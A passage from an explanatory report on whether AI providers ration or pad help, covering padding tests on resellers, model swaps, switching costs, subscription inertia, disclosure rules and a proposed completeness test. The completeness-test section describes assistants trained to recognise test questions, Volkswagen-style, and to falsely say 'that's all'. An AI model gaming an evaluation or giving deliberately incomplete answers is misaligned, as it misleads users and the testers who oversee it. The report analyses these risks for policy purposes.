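All of these methods worked in laboratories, which shows only that a provider could use them. Chen and colleagues also looked for padding in live services. Their test is to ask a question twice, the second time with a request to set out the reasoning step by step. A service that doesn't pad its answers should give a much longer answer the second time. One that already pads has less room to lengthen its answers, so the request makes little difference. In laboratory trials, the test detected padding 85 per cent of the time on average across providers that padded different shares of their answers, and its false-alarm rate averaged less than 2 per cent.

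The researchers applied the test to 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT models, and it flagged seven. They stress that this doesn't prove deliberate padding, because they couldn't see how the services worked. Newer models may also respond less to a request for reasoning. All seven flagged services advertised models from the GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 families, while the four that advertised the older GPT-4o mini all scored zero. Running the same test on models bought directly from OpenAI would help settle this.

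There is better evidence that some sellers swap models, as with the reseller that appeared to supply a cheap open-source model in place of GPT-5. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers traced 17 unofficial services to 187 academic papers, so model swaps can distort published research as well as leave customers overcharged. They also cite a 2026 audit of commercial gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' models. The audit found undisclosed model swaps and bills that deviated by up to 62.8 per cent, though some of the billing differences could be mistakes.

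These findings concern resellers and gateways. None of the studies found that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google misreported tokens, padded answers or secretly swapped models in the services they sell directly. The large providers also have more reputation to lose than an obscure reseller. But the test for padding covers only text users can see, so it can't detect needless hidden reasoning.

### What the proposed remedies must measure

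Audits can check several parts of a bill if the auditor has the right information. An auditor checking a token count needs the full text and the rules for dividing it into tokens. Most methods for detecting a swapped model need a trusted copy of the real one. Providers of open-weight models could use secure hardware or cryptographic proofs to show that they ran the promised model as promised. This is much harder for companies that keep their models secret. Users can also set a spending limit without measuring the service, but this only limits their loss.

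Even a perfect audit of this kind shows what the provider did but not what the task required. It gives users verifiability, which achieved little by itself in the laboratory. To find out whether the computation was necessary, an auditor would have to rerun the same tasks with less of it and see whether the answers got worse. This is practical for mathematics or programming, but much harder for advice such as a list of cars.

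Medicine deals with overtreatment partly by separating doctors from pharmacies, so that the person who prescribes a drug doesn't profit from selling it. An independent company could similarly decide how much reasoning a task needs before passing it to an AI provider. It would have to predict how much the answer would improve with more reasoning, and it must not earn a commission on the tokens used.

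If customers pay only for results, nobody has to measure computation, just as a garage could charge a fixed price and collect it only if the car runs. The provider bears the cost of any needless reasoning, so it has no reason to pad, and it earns nothing from an answer that fails. This requires both sides to be able to tell whether the answer succeeded. A software company could agree to pay for each program that passes a set of tests, but the tests would have to cover everything the company cared about. Under a contract for "suitable cars", a customer would still have to pay for a list of five that left out the best three.

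A single price also makes customers with easy tasks subsidise those with hard ones. A rival can attract the easy tasks with a lower price, which leaves the original provider with only the hard ones and forces it to charge more. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model avoids this by assuming that customers stay with the garage that examined the car. AI users can often get a second opinion for a few cents, so contracts might need different prices for easy and hard tasks. Someone would then have to measure difficulty, and a provider that did so itself could exaggerate it. A fixed price can also give AI users less reason to write clear instructions, just as car owners who pay the same for any repair have less reason to look after the car.

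Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid for a user's task. Each provider states how good its answers will be and what it will charge. An independent platform gives the task to the provider whose offer would leave the user with the largest gain, and sets the payment by this rule:

payment = value of the winner's answers − gain offered by the runner-up

In their two-provider example, the weaker provider can offer answers worth $1.00 that cost it $0.50 to produce, a gain of $0.50. The stronger provider wins with low computation. Its answers are worth $1.40, and it receives $0.90, which leaves $0.65 after its cost of $0.25. With high computation it would receive $1.30 but spend $1.00, leaving only $0.30. The stronger provider keeps any value it adds beyond the runner-up's offer, so it chooses the level of computation that produces the largest total gain.

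The user doesn't necessarily gain from this. In the example, the user gets 50 cents from the auction, slightly less than the 55 cents in the ordinary market, and the provider receives all the improvement. Users did better in the simulations. They gained 29 per cent more in the market of nine providers, where the winner generated two answers per question instead of the usual 16, and 2.8 per cent more in the market of three reasoning models. Providers' profits fell by 28 per cent in the larger market but tripled in the smaller one.

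The auction requires the most difficult measurement, because the platform must express the quality of an answer in money. It can prevent exaggerated bids by grading a sample of the winner's answers and basing the payment on the grades. But as with contracts that pay for results, the grades would have to cover everything the user cared about. The platform would also have to watch for collusion, since a runner-up could increase the winner's payment by deliberately making a poor offer. Providers that expected lower profits might not join unless the platform brought them enough customers.

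## Would dissatisfied users leave?

Users who realise that an assistant is helping them less than it could may still stay, because switching to a rival takes money or time, or is inconvenient. Economists call this a **switching cost**. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, found that it can let competing sellers charge as much as a cartel would. Two services may be identical to a new buyer, but once she has learned to use one and stored her work there, the other is worth less to her. Each seller can then raise its price without losing existing customers. But sellers who expect those profits compete hard for new customers, which can give buyers some or all of the money back.

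### When an early discount makes up for later charges

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain this with a model in which two firms compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can promise what it will charge in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant costs $20 a month to supply and that switching to another is $6 worth of trouble for the user. In the second month, the provider that already has the user can charge $26, because its rival can't go below $20. Both providers want that extra $6, so they bid the first month's price down to $14. The user pays $40 over the two months, which is what the service cost to supply. The total is the same even if the user doesn't expect the increase.

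When the relationship lasts longer, the price increase can be much smaller. Suppose new providers can enter freely, and each user has a 95 per cent chance of still needing an assistant the next month. If we ignore interest, newcomers pay $14.30 and everyone else pays $20.30. An existing user could switch to another provider and pay $14.30 as a newcomer, but the trouble of switching, valued at $6, would bring the total to the same $20.30.

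In practice, users often get less back. Providers may spend the expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, and they can't cut the price of a free plan. If a provider charges old and new customers the same, a price cut to win newcomers also reduces what it earns from customers who would have stayed anyway. In *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, Beggs and Klemperer (1992) modelled two firms in a market where new customers keep arriving and some old ones leave, and found that switching costs raised prices and profits.

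Buyers who think ahead can weaken competition further. Klemperer's *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (1987) explains that these buyers know a firm with many customers will charge more later, so a low price today attracts fewer of them. Cabral (2012) finds, however, that switching costs strengthen competition in markets that are already very competitive and weaken it where it was already weak.

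Farrell and Klemperer note that firms can also exploit locked-in customers through low quality, and that agreeing on a price in advance doesn't prevent this if the contract can't specify quality. Rationing help would be exploitation of this kind. An early discount is less likely to make up for it, because a discount can repay users in full only if the provider gains as much as they lose. Suppose the provider in the first example leaves the second month's price at $20 but spreads its help over more exchanges. The user loses $6 worth of time, while the provider gains only $2 from extra advertisements. Competition then cuts the first month's price by only $2, to $18. The user pays $38 over the two months, and her lost time brings the total cost to $44 instead of $40.

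The effort of switching also limits how much users lose only if they notice the loss. A car buyer who never learns of the three missing cars can lose far more than the minute it would have taken to ask another assistant.

### What ties a user to an assistant

Most of what AI users would lose by leaving builds up as they use the service.

| What holds the user | What leaving would cost | What makes it easier |
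|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Explaining one's circumstances and preferences again | Importing the memory into the new assistant |
| Past chats | Losing drafts, research and earlier decisions | Exporting chats, or keeping important work elsewhere |
| Connected tools | Setting up email, files and other software again | Common interfaces that work with several assistants |
| Habit | Learning a new service's strengths and weaknesses | Using a second assistant alongside the first |
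| Workplace contract | Persuading an employer to change supplier | Short contracts, or a choice of assistants at work |

How hard it is to switch providers depends on the task as much as on the user. Someone who wants a list of cars can paste the same question into a rival's free plan, but a job seeker whose assistant has worked on her CV for three months would have to explain the whole history again.

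Connected tools are becoming easier to move between assistants. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking assistants to other software, in 2024, and OpenAI later adopted it. Developers who buy AI by the token can often change models with a few lines of code, although they have to check that their product still works. Employees have less freedom to switch, because those who notice an incomplete answer rarely sign the contract, and the employer who pays the bill doesn't see the answers.

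### How many people use a second assistant

**Multi-homing**, or using several competing services at once, lets people compare answers. The car buyer who asks two assistants the same question may discover that one of them left out the best cars. She can then send her next question to the other without cancelling anything.

Few Americans regularly use more than one chatbot app. According to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), 86 per cent of chatbot app users in the United States used only one in the second quarter of 2026, 11 per cent used two and 3 per cent three or more. Apptopia, an app analytics firm, counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. The venture capital firm a16z reported a similar pattern. For most of 2025, fewer than a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another leading provider, and only 9 per cent of consumers paid for more than one of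 ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor.

Surveys give a different impression from Apptopia's figures. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 60 per cent of AI users turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57 per cent to Gemini, and concludes that people switch by task. Both findings could be true, since a survey can count someone who tried Gemini once, while Apptopia's figures leave out occasional use. Occasionally asking a second assistant may be enough when choosing a car, but it won't reveal that the first one routinely leaves things out.

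Apptopia also tracked four groups for 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival app: ChatGPT users who tried Claude, Claude users who tried ChatGPT, and Grok users who tried either. In three of the groups, people kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. Only the ChatGPT users who tried Claude cut back, spending 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT. People may have downloaded a second app because they had more work for AI in general, so the comparison doesn't prove that trying a rival makes them more loyal. But most of them didn't abandon the first app when they had an alternative.

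Market shares have nevertheless moved quickly. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, put ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent of global users at the end of May, Gemini at 27.7 and Claude at 10.3, according to PYMNTS.

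ChatGPT's share can fall without users leaving. Its app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026 (Sensor Tower, 2026), so its share fell because rivals grew faster. Those rivals may not have grown by giving better answers. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) notes that Gemini's growth sped up around September 2025, when Google was building Gemini more deeply into its search engine.

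Published figures suggest that ChatGPT keeps its users better than its rivals do. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* cites Apptopia data from early 2026 in which ChatGPT lost 25 per cent of its users, while Claude and Grok each lost 36 per cent. ChatGPT's monthly users are also the most likely to return on any given day, according to Similarweb. Users may stay because they are satisfied, out of habit, or because the chatbot has stored their history, so these figures can't show how many would leave if the answers got worse.

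### The ChatGPT uninstalls of February 2026

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US Department of War after Anthropic had refused a partnership. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before, a figure that news reports soon repeated. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

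Lee gives only percentage changes, not the number of people who left, and a large percentage rise in uninstalls could still be a small loss of users. For example, if one American user in 2,000 normally deleted the app each day, tripling that rate would mean that 0.6 per cent of users deleted it over the four days, instead of 0.2 per cent.

Lee's other figures suggest a modest loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but many people may use an assistant less at weekends. The number was only 2 per cent lower than on Monday 23 February. Website visits were 17 per cent lower than on that Monday, though a Sunday is hard to compare with a working day. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3 per cent on the following Monday.

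Claude gained more in relative terms than ChatGPT lost. It reached the top of Apple's US App Store that Saturday, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. Similarweb found that visits to Claude's website then roughly doubled two months in a row, although the protest was probably not the only cause.

The episode is a poor guide to how people would respond to slightly worse answers. Everyone heard about the agreement at the same time, and those who objected had an obvious alternative. With rationing, users would receive incomplete answers one at a time, in private, and each might blame the question or the limits of AI. This suggests that rationing would drive away fewer people than the Pentagon agreement did. But the agreement didn't make ChatGPT less useful, so someone who cared only about good answers had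 no reason to leave. Users who noticed that the help had got worse might be more willing to leave, and less likely to return once the news had faded.

Surveys show a slower change. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* cites YouGov polls of US adults who had recently used AI. Between February and July 2026, the share who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points to 33.7 per cent, while Gemini's share rose by 6.8 points to 18.2 per cent. That period includes the Pentagon agreement and the complaints about teasers, so the polls can't separate their effects from the effect of Google's wider reach.

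Even a small loss of users can get a company's attention. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had rushed its announcement, and he promised to amend the contract. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT within days of the public complaints about teasers.

### Subscribers who forget to cancel

Some people go on paying for a service they hardly use. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. The average loss was about $600 over the whole membership.

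Overconfidence seems to explain much of this. In a survey, people expected to go to the gym 9.5 times a month, more than twice the actual average. Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them roughly $160 to $200 at $70 to $85 a month. Members on the monthly contract were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a full year, because the annual contract expired unless the member renewed it.

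The same two economists had argued in *Contract Design and Self Control* (2004) that companies design contracts around such mistakes. When customers underestimate how likely they are to renew, companies profit by adding switching costs and charging more later. The predictions matched contracts for credit cards, mobile phones, health clubs and mail-order goods, among others.

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) estimated how much sellers gain from subscribers who fail to cancel. They used data from a large US payment card network on ten popular subscriptions, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. When a bank replaces a card that has expired or been stolen, the subscriber usually has to enter new details and so decide whether to renew. Cancellations rose sharply in those months for all ten services. Many subscribers had evidently kept paying for a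 service they wouldn't have chosen to renew.

The researchers couldn't tell whether people had forgotten their subscriptions or found cancelling too much trouble, so they estimated a separate model for each explanation. If forgetting was the cause, it raised the sellers' revenue by 87 per cent on average, ranging from 14 to more than 200 per cent. If the trouble of cancelling was the cause, the average increase was 120 per cent. Making subscribers choose every six months whether to renew would have removed 45 to 48 per cent of the extra revenue.

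Both estimates assume a fixed set of original subscribers. But some people don't sign up because they expect to forget to cancel, as Einav and colleagues note from a newspaper experiment in Europe, so the full gain to sellers is probably smaller than estimated. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People who use an assistant every day are unlikely to forget that they pay for it, but those who subscribed for one project easily could.

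In the forgetting model, a subscriber considers cancelling in 18 per cent of months, on average across the ten services. At that rate, someone who no longer wanted a $20 AI plan would make between four and five more payments on average, or about $91 in total, before cancelling. The provider therefore risks less revenue by giving that person cheaper, weaker answers. Providers don't benefit from this inertia on metered plans, because customers pay only when they use the service.

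Inertia also makes retention a less reliable sign of satisfaction. Some OpenAI subscribers who are still paying after a year may have stopped using the service, like the gym members who stopped going two months before they cancelled.

### How much worse Google could make its search results

The best evidence on how users respond to lower quality comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In 2020, Google studied the effect of making its search results worse for about three months. On Google's scale of search quality, the decline was equivalent to losing twice the information in Wikipedia, yet global search revenue fell by only 0.66 to 0.99 per cent.

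In August 2024, the court cited the study as direct evidence that Google had monopoly power, since a company facing strong competition would lose customers if it made its product that much worse. A Google executive testified that a larger decline in quality might have driven away far more people than the study implied, so the study's results may not apply to very bad answers. But the response to a moderate decline matters more for rationing.

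The revenue figure may also understate how strongly users reacted. Someone who gets poor results may search again and see more advertisements, which would offset some of the revenue lost from people who left.

If users of the metered plan in the earlier illustration reacted just as weakly to drip-feeding, an extra 1 per cent of them would leave over three months. Monthly retention would fall from 95 to about 94.7 per cent, far above the 92.5 per cent at which drip-feeding stops raising profit. The provider's profit per user would rise from $80 to more than $110.

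AI providers face stronger competition than Google did. Google handled about 89 per cent of general searches in the United States, and exclusive distribution agreements helped it keep its monopoly, according to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* on remedies. No assistant has a share that large. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to stop making exclusive agreements but let it keep Chrome and continue paying for distribution.

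But Google's users could leave more easily than many AI users can. Search is free, a rival's website takes seconds to open, and the court found that Microsoft's Bing was about as good on desktop computers. Most people stayed anyway because they were used to Google, it was the default on their device, or they didn't notice the decline. An assistant preinstalled on a phone or built into office software could keep its users for the same reasons, even if switching to a rival were free and effortless.

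### Taking one's data to a rival

Data portability laws are meant to reduce switching costs by letting people take their information with them when they change providers. Farrell and Klemperer favour such policies because firms, especially dominant ones, probably make their products incompatible too often.

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. They can also ask for a direct transfer where this is technically feasible. California's privacy law gives residents a right to a portable copy of their data. For business customers, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching since September 2025, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. The Act may also cover some AI services that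 companies buy as online software.

These rights may not cover everything an assistant remembers about a user. The European right covers messages and uploaded files, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about a person. A job seeker could take her questions and CV drafts to a rival, but perhaps not the assistant's notes on which employers would suit her. The law also does not require the rival to accept the data or make good use of it.

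Companies trying to win customers have their own reasons to make switching easier. Claude's downloads surged in February, shortly after Anthropic released a tool for importing memory, and Lee suggests that the tool may have helped new users commit to Claude. A market leader gains less from such tools, because more of the people using them would be leaving than arriving.

Portability may do more against poor quality than against high prices. In the two-month example, reducing the switching cost from $6 to $1 would lower the second month's price from $26 to $21 but raise the first month's from $14 to $19, so the user would still pay $40. If the provider exploits users by drip-feeding instead, a user who notices would put up with only $1 worth of wasted time. If the provider's gain shrinks in proportion, the two months would cost her about $40.67 instead of $44, including the wasted time.

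This helps only users who notice the shortfall, but portability can also help users notice it. If the job seeker could copy three months of history into a second assistant, she could ask both for suitable vacancies and compare the lists fairly. At present, the rival's list may be shorter only because it has less information about her. The test would reduce her privacy, since a second company would hold her employment history and whatever else she had told the first assistant.

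## Would disclosure rules correct the problem?

A law could require AI providers to disclose what users can't easily find out for themselves, such as the full price of a plan, the user's remaining allowance, how complete the answers are, or the goals the provider pursues when it trains and adjusts its models. Each disclosure would help against different forms of rationing.

| Rule | What an AI provider would have to do | What it could reach | What it would miss |
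|---|---|---|---|
| Full price early | Show likely monthly spending, including extra usage, before sign-up | Drip-feeding and padding that add to the bill | Anything on a free or flat-fee plan |
| Usage warning | Alert users before paid credits start | The same, just before the user pays | Whether the task needed that much use |
| Quality report | Publish test results on how complete first answers are | Withholding and drip-feeding | Padding, unless the test also counts tokens |
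| Statement of goals | Say which measures decide how its models behave | Rationing that staff chose, or noticed and kept | Accidents that nobody noticed |

Firms in other industries already have to show prices and send usage warnings, so there is evidence on how well those rules work. There is much less evidence on the other two.

### Showing the full price early

The ticket resale site StubHub tested price disclosure on several million visitors in August 2015. From the start, half of its US visitors saw prices that included StubHub's fees, which were about 15 per cent of the ticket price. The other half saw the fees only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) found that showing the fees late made visitors 14 per cent more likely to buy and raised total spending by 21 per cent. At least 28 per cent of the extra revenue came from people choosing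 more expensive seats.

Many visitors left when the fees appeared at checkout. Only 19 per cent of those who reached that page bought tickets, compared with 33 per cent when the full price had been shown from the start. But showing the fees late brought so many more people to checkout that StubHub still sold more. Experience helped only a little, since people who had visited the site at least ten times before still spent 15 per cent more when the fees came late. Showing the fees late also did not seem to drive customers away. Buyers who had first seen them at checkout were 3.3 per cent less likely to abandon StubHub over the following year, although Blake and colleagues caution that a smooth purchase may have persuaded some of them to return.

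StubHub had shown full prices since January 2014, while Ticketmaster and others added fees at checkout. After the experiment, StubHub began adding fees at checkout across its whole site. It gave up honest pricing because hiding fees earned more, as Gabaix and Laibson's theory would predict, and that is a reason for a rule that binds every seller. But the experiment can't show how much such a rule would save buyers, because some visitors put off by StubHub's full prices may have bought from a site that hid its fees.

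Revealing fees late doesn't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. More people began a purchase, but enough dropped out to cancel the gain.

Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, varied the size of shipping charges in online auctions and how openly the seller disclosed them. Raising a hidden shipping charge increased the seller's total revenue, so bidders did not reduce their bids by the full amount. When the charge was low, the seller earned more by disclosing it. A disclosure rule is therefore needed for sellers with high charges, since those with low charges already have a reason to disclose them. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Hossain and Morgan reported that moving part of the price into shipping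 no longer affected revenue once the seller explicitly disclosed the charge.

A ticket fee is a fixed percentage, but nobody knows at sign-up how much extra usage an AI subscriber will buy. A label could give the average subscriber's bill, but that can hide a difference in what most subscribers pay. In the earlier illustration, with invented prices, 60 per cent of subscribers pay $8 for the plan and $20 for extra usage, and the rest pay only the $8. Their average bill is $20, the same as on the honest plan, but a label that gave the median bill would show $28 against $20.

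Metered plans need a different label, one that shows the price per finished task. Unlike a price per token, this would expose a model that uses three times as many tokens as its rivals. An audit can confirm how many tokens the model used, but not whether the task needed that many.

### Warning people before they overspend

In 2013, US mobile phone companies agreed to alert customers who were about to exceed their monthly allowance. Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used the 2002 to 2004 phone bills of university students on one national carrier to predict what such alerts would have done. On plans costing $35 to $55 a month, about 20 per cent of the students ran up extra charges of around $20 a month, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM professor explores impact of cellphone bill-shock warnings*.

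If prices had stayed the same, alerts would have saved each student about $103 a year. But Grubb and Osborne predicted that carriers would have raised their fixed monthly fees to replace the lost income, leaving the average customer $33 a year worse off than without alerts. They also found that the students underestimated how much their calling would vary from month to month. Without this overconfidence, alerts would have had almost no effect.

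Chen, Jiang and Syed Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Model of the Effects of “Bill Shock” Regulation*, reached the opposite conclusion with nationally representative data. In their simulation, carriers respond to alerts by cutting fixed fees, allowances and overage prices. The number of subscribing households rises from 41 to 49 million, and consumers gain $132 million a month. This gain is about $32 a year per subscribing household, close to the amount the students lost.

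The studies reach different results partly because they make different assumptions about customers. In Chen, Jiang and Syed Shah's model, customers can't keep track of how much they have used but are right on average, whereas in Grubb and Osborne's model they make a systematic mistake that carriers profit from. Both results are model predictions, and neither study includes data on what carriers charged after the alerts began.

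*Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes field experiments in which major British banks automatically signed customers up for text messages warning them when they were about to incur a charge. Charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items fell by 17 to 19 per cent. Adding an earlier warning made no statistically significant difference. Because the alerts went to only some of each bank's customers, the experiments can't show how banks would change their prices if everyone received the texts. Grubb's theoretical work suggests that customers might gain even after other fees changed, according to Boston College Libraries (2015).

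If the timing matters as much for AI, a notice sent when a subscriber starts using paid credits, such as Anthropic's, should work better than one sent when 80 per cent of the allowance is gone. Subscribers would not learn from either notice that they reached the limit because answers came in instalments.

Warnings could also backfire, as they did in the student study. Teaching only some naive users to avoid the extra charge would raise the plan's price, and more people would spend effort avoiding the charge (the curse of debiasing). Warnings should work better if avoiding the charge takes no effort, for instance if the notice includes a button that switches to a cheaper model.

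### Limiting the charge as well as disclosing it

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 required disclosures and limited fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured its effects using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. The law covered consumer cards but not very similar small-business cards, so they compared how the two changed over time.

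The limits on fees saved consumers an estimated $11.9 billion a year. Borrowers with low credit scores saved about $58 per account each year, and others saved about $8. Most of the savings for borrowers with low scores came from paying less in fees for exceeding the credit limit, which banks could now charge only if the customer had agreed to them in advance.

The law also required monthly statements to compare the cost of making only minimum payments with the cost of paying off the balance in 36 months. The share of accounts paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 per cent. This saved at most $57 million a year in interest, about 0.5 per cent of what the fee limits saved.

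Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the money through higher interest rates. Their best estimate of the offset was about zero, though they could not rule out one of up to 61 per cent. They explain that limiting one fee can lower the total cost to customers only if competition is imperfect and customers overlook some of the fees. Under perfect competition, firms would have no profit to give up. If customers always compared total prices, a bank could replace the lost fee with an equal amount of interest without losing customers.

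These studies differ partly because they measure different stages of the same process. Both groups of StubHub visitors chose from the same tickets at the same underlying prices, so the experiment measured only how buyers reacted. The phone studies also predicted how sellers would react, which could undo the benefit. The credit card study measured how sellers had actually reacted after more than two years. The fee limits it examined also protected customers who never read a disclosure, which is probably why the limits achieved so much more than the new statements.

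A limit on extra charges could stop AI providers from hiding them, even in a perfectly competitive market. In the illustration, hiding the charge is profitable only while 60 per cent of it exceeds the $5 of effort needed to avoid it. A cap of $8 would bring in only $4.80 per subscriber, so an honest plan could win over the savvy users. Everyone would then pay $20 in total. Naive users would save $8, and savvy users would lose the $7 discount that naive users had been paying for.

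However, a bank spends little when a customer exceeds a credit limit, whereas extra AI usage adds computing costs. A provider that couldn't recover those costs would cut off heavy users. A rule like the one on over-limit fees seems safer, because it would let providers charge the full cost but forbid them to spend a subscriber's credits without clear consent. A similar rule for answers that leave out cars would first require measuring how complete the answers are.

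### A test of completeness

A completeness rule would need a standard, a test and someone to run it. The tester could ask several assistants the same questions through ordinary accounts, since a provider's standing instructions may apply only to those accounts. After the first answer, the tester would keep asking whether there was anything else until two replies in a row added nothing useful. Experts who didn't know which service gave each answer would then decide which items were correct and useful, and weight the better ones more heavily.

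The results would give two scores:

own score = useful content in the first answer ÷ useful content in all of that assistant's answers

shared score = useful content in the first answer ÷ useful content found by all the assistants together

In this invented example, the assistants find ten suitable cars between them, and every car counts equally.

| | Cars in first answer | Cars after follow-ups | Own score | Shared score |
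|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5 | 8 | 63% | 50% |
| Assistant B | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Assistant C | 8 | 8 | 100% | 80% |

Assistant A may be rationing help. Assistant B gives the buyer no more help at first than Assistant A does, but its low shared score could mean that it is a weaker model. Without each assistant's own score, the tester couldn't distinguish rationing from weakness. Assistant A might also have found the last three cars only because each follow-up gave it more time to reason, so the tester should check whether it can list all eight when asked for everything at once.

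Comparing plans from the same provider would give better evidence of motive. If Assistant A scored 63 per cent on an ad-funded tier and 95 per cent on a flat-fee plan with the same model, lack of ability couldn't explain the difference. It also couldn't explain a sudden fall in the score in the month the provider introduced advertisements, unless the provider had also changed the model.

Small differences would take many trials to detect, because the same assistant answers differently each time. If one service gives a full list 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, a tester needs about 80 trials of each to have a good chance of telling them apart. If the second figure is 75 per cent, the tester needs about 1,100 of each. An expert who spent ten minutes grading each answer would then need about 180 hours per service, even without the follow-ups.

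A provider could game the test in several ways. It could train its assistant to say "that's all" when asked for more, which would raise its own score to 100 per cent while making it less helpful. The shared score would not improve, so the tester should publish both. The provider could also train the assistant to pad its first answer with everything vaguely relevant, which the experts could discourage by deducting points for clutter. Finally, it could train the assistant to recognise test questions, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Secret questions that changed every month would make this harder, as would having volunteers ask them from their own accounts.

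The tester should be a public body or a consumer organisation that pays for ordinary subscriptions, because a company paid by the providers would have reason to be lenient. Once a trusted score existed, buyers could draw conclusions from a provider's refusal to publish it, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires.

Buyers would still have to see the score. In Huang and Xiao's car-rental simulation, sellers could earn a transparency badge by listing the two extra charges and not obstructing cancellation. On average, 5.6 of the six sellers held the badge, and renters valued it at about $6.50. But the simulated renters read the terms on most days, whereas field research that Huang and Xiao cite found that at most 1 per cent of real shoppers open a licence agreement. A completeness score would therefore help most if it appeared next to the price, where people choose a plan.

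### Revealing what a provider optimises

Rules could also require a provider to state which measures it uses to train its models and to decide which version to release. In the hypothetical test described earlier, more people returned after getting answers with teasers than after getting complete ones. For the disclosure to be useful, the company would need to say that it kept the version with teasers for that reason, because readers could not identify the measure from a statement like "We care about long-term value."

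Few users would read such statements or know how to interpret them. They would matter more to journalists, rivals and regulators, because a false one would give a regulator grounds to act. A regulator could also check a statement against internal records, which users can't do with OpenAI's current promise not to optimise for time spent.

In August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a similar policy for prices. Companies that secretly vary prices based on what they think each customer will pay could face federal charges under the policy, according to ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026). An AI provider that gave more or less complete answers depending on each user's value to advertisers would be doing much the same with quality, but the proposal concerns prices.

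### The law in December 2026

American law has rules for selling and cancelling subscriptions, but few about the service subscribers receive in between. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 applies to online subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. Sellers must disclose the important terms before they take payment details, get informed consent to the charge, and offer a simple way to stop recurring charges.

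In 2024 the FTC adopted a stricter rule requiring cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). The decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*). The FTC began again in March 2026 by asking for public comments, but it could still decide to take no further action (Covington, 2026, *FTC launches new rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*). New York City adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July (Bode, 2026, *click to cancel*).

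The FTC still enforces the 2010 law. In January 2026 it accused JustAnswer, a website where people pay to ask experts questions, of advertising access for $1 to $5 while charging up to $125 a month. JustAnswer sells answers, as AI providers do, but the allegations Rijo describes concern the price, not whether the answers were complete. In October the agency sued a contact lens retailer over hidden fees and poorly disclosed cancellation terms, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*.

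The same newsletter describes FTC letters warning 24 health care companies that a price can be deceptive if it covers only part of the expected treatment. By analogy, a $20 plan might be deceptive if the provider knew that most subscribers would need extra usage to finish ordinary tasks. The general ban on deception should also cover a teaser that promises three better cars when none exist. The ban would be harder to apply to an assistant that lists five cars and claims nothing about the rest.

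Laws on manipulative chatbots mostly address harms other than rationing help. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier draft came closer to addressing rationing because it also restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part.

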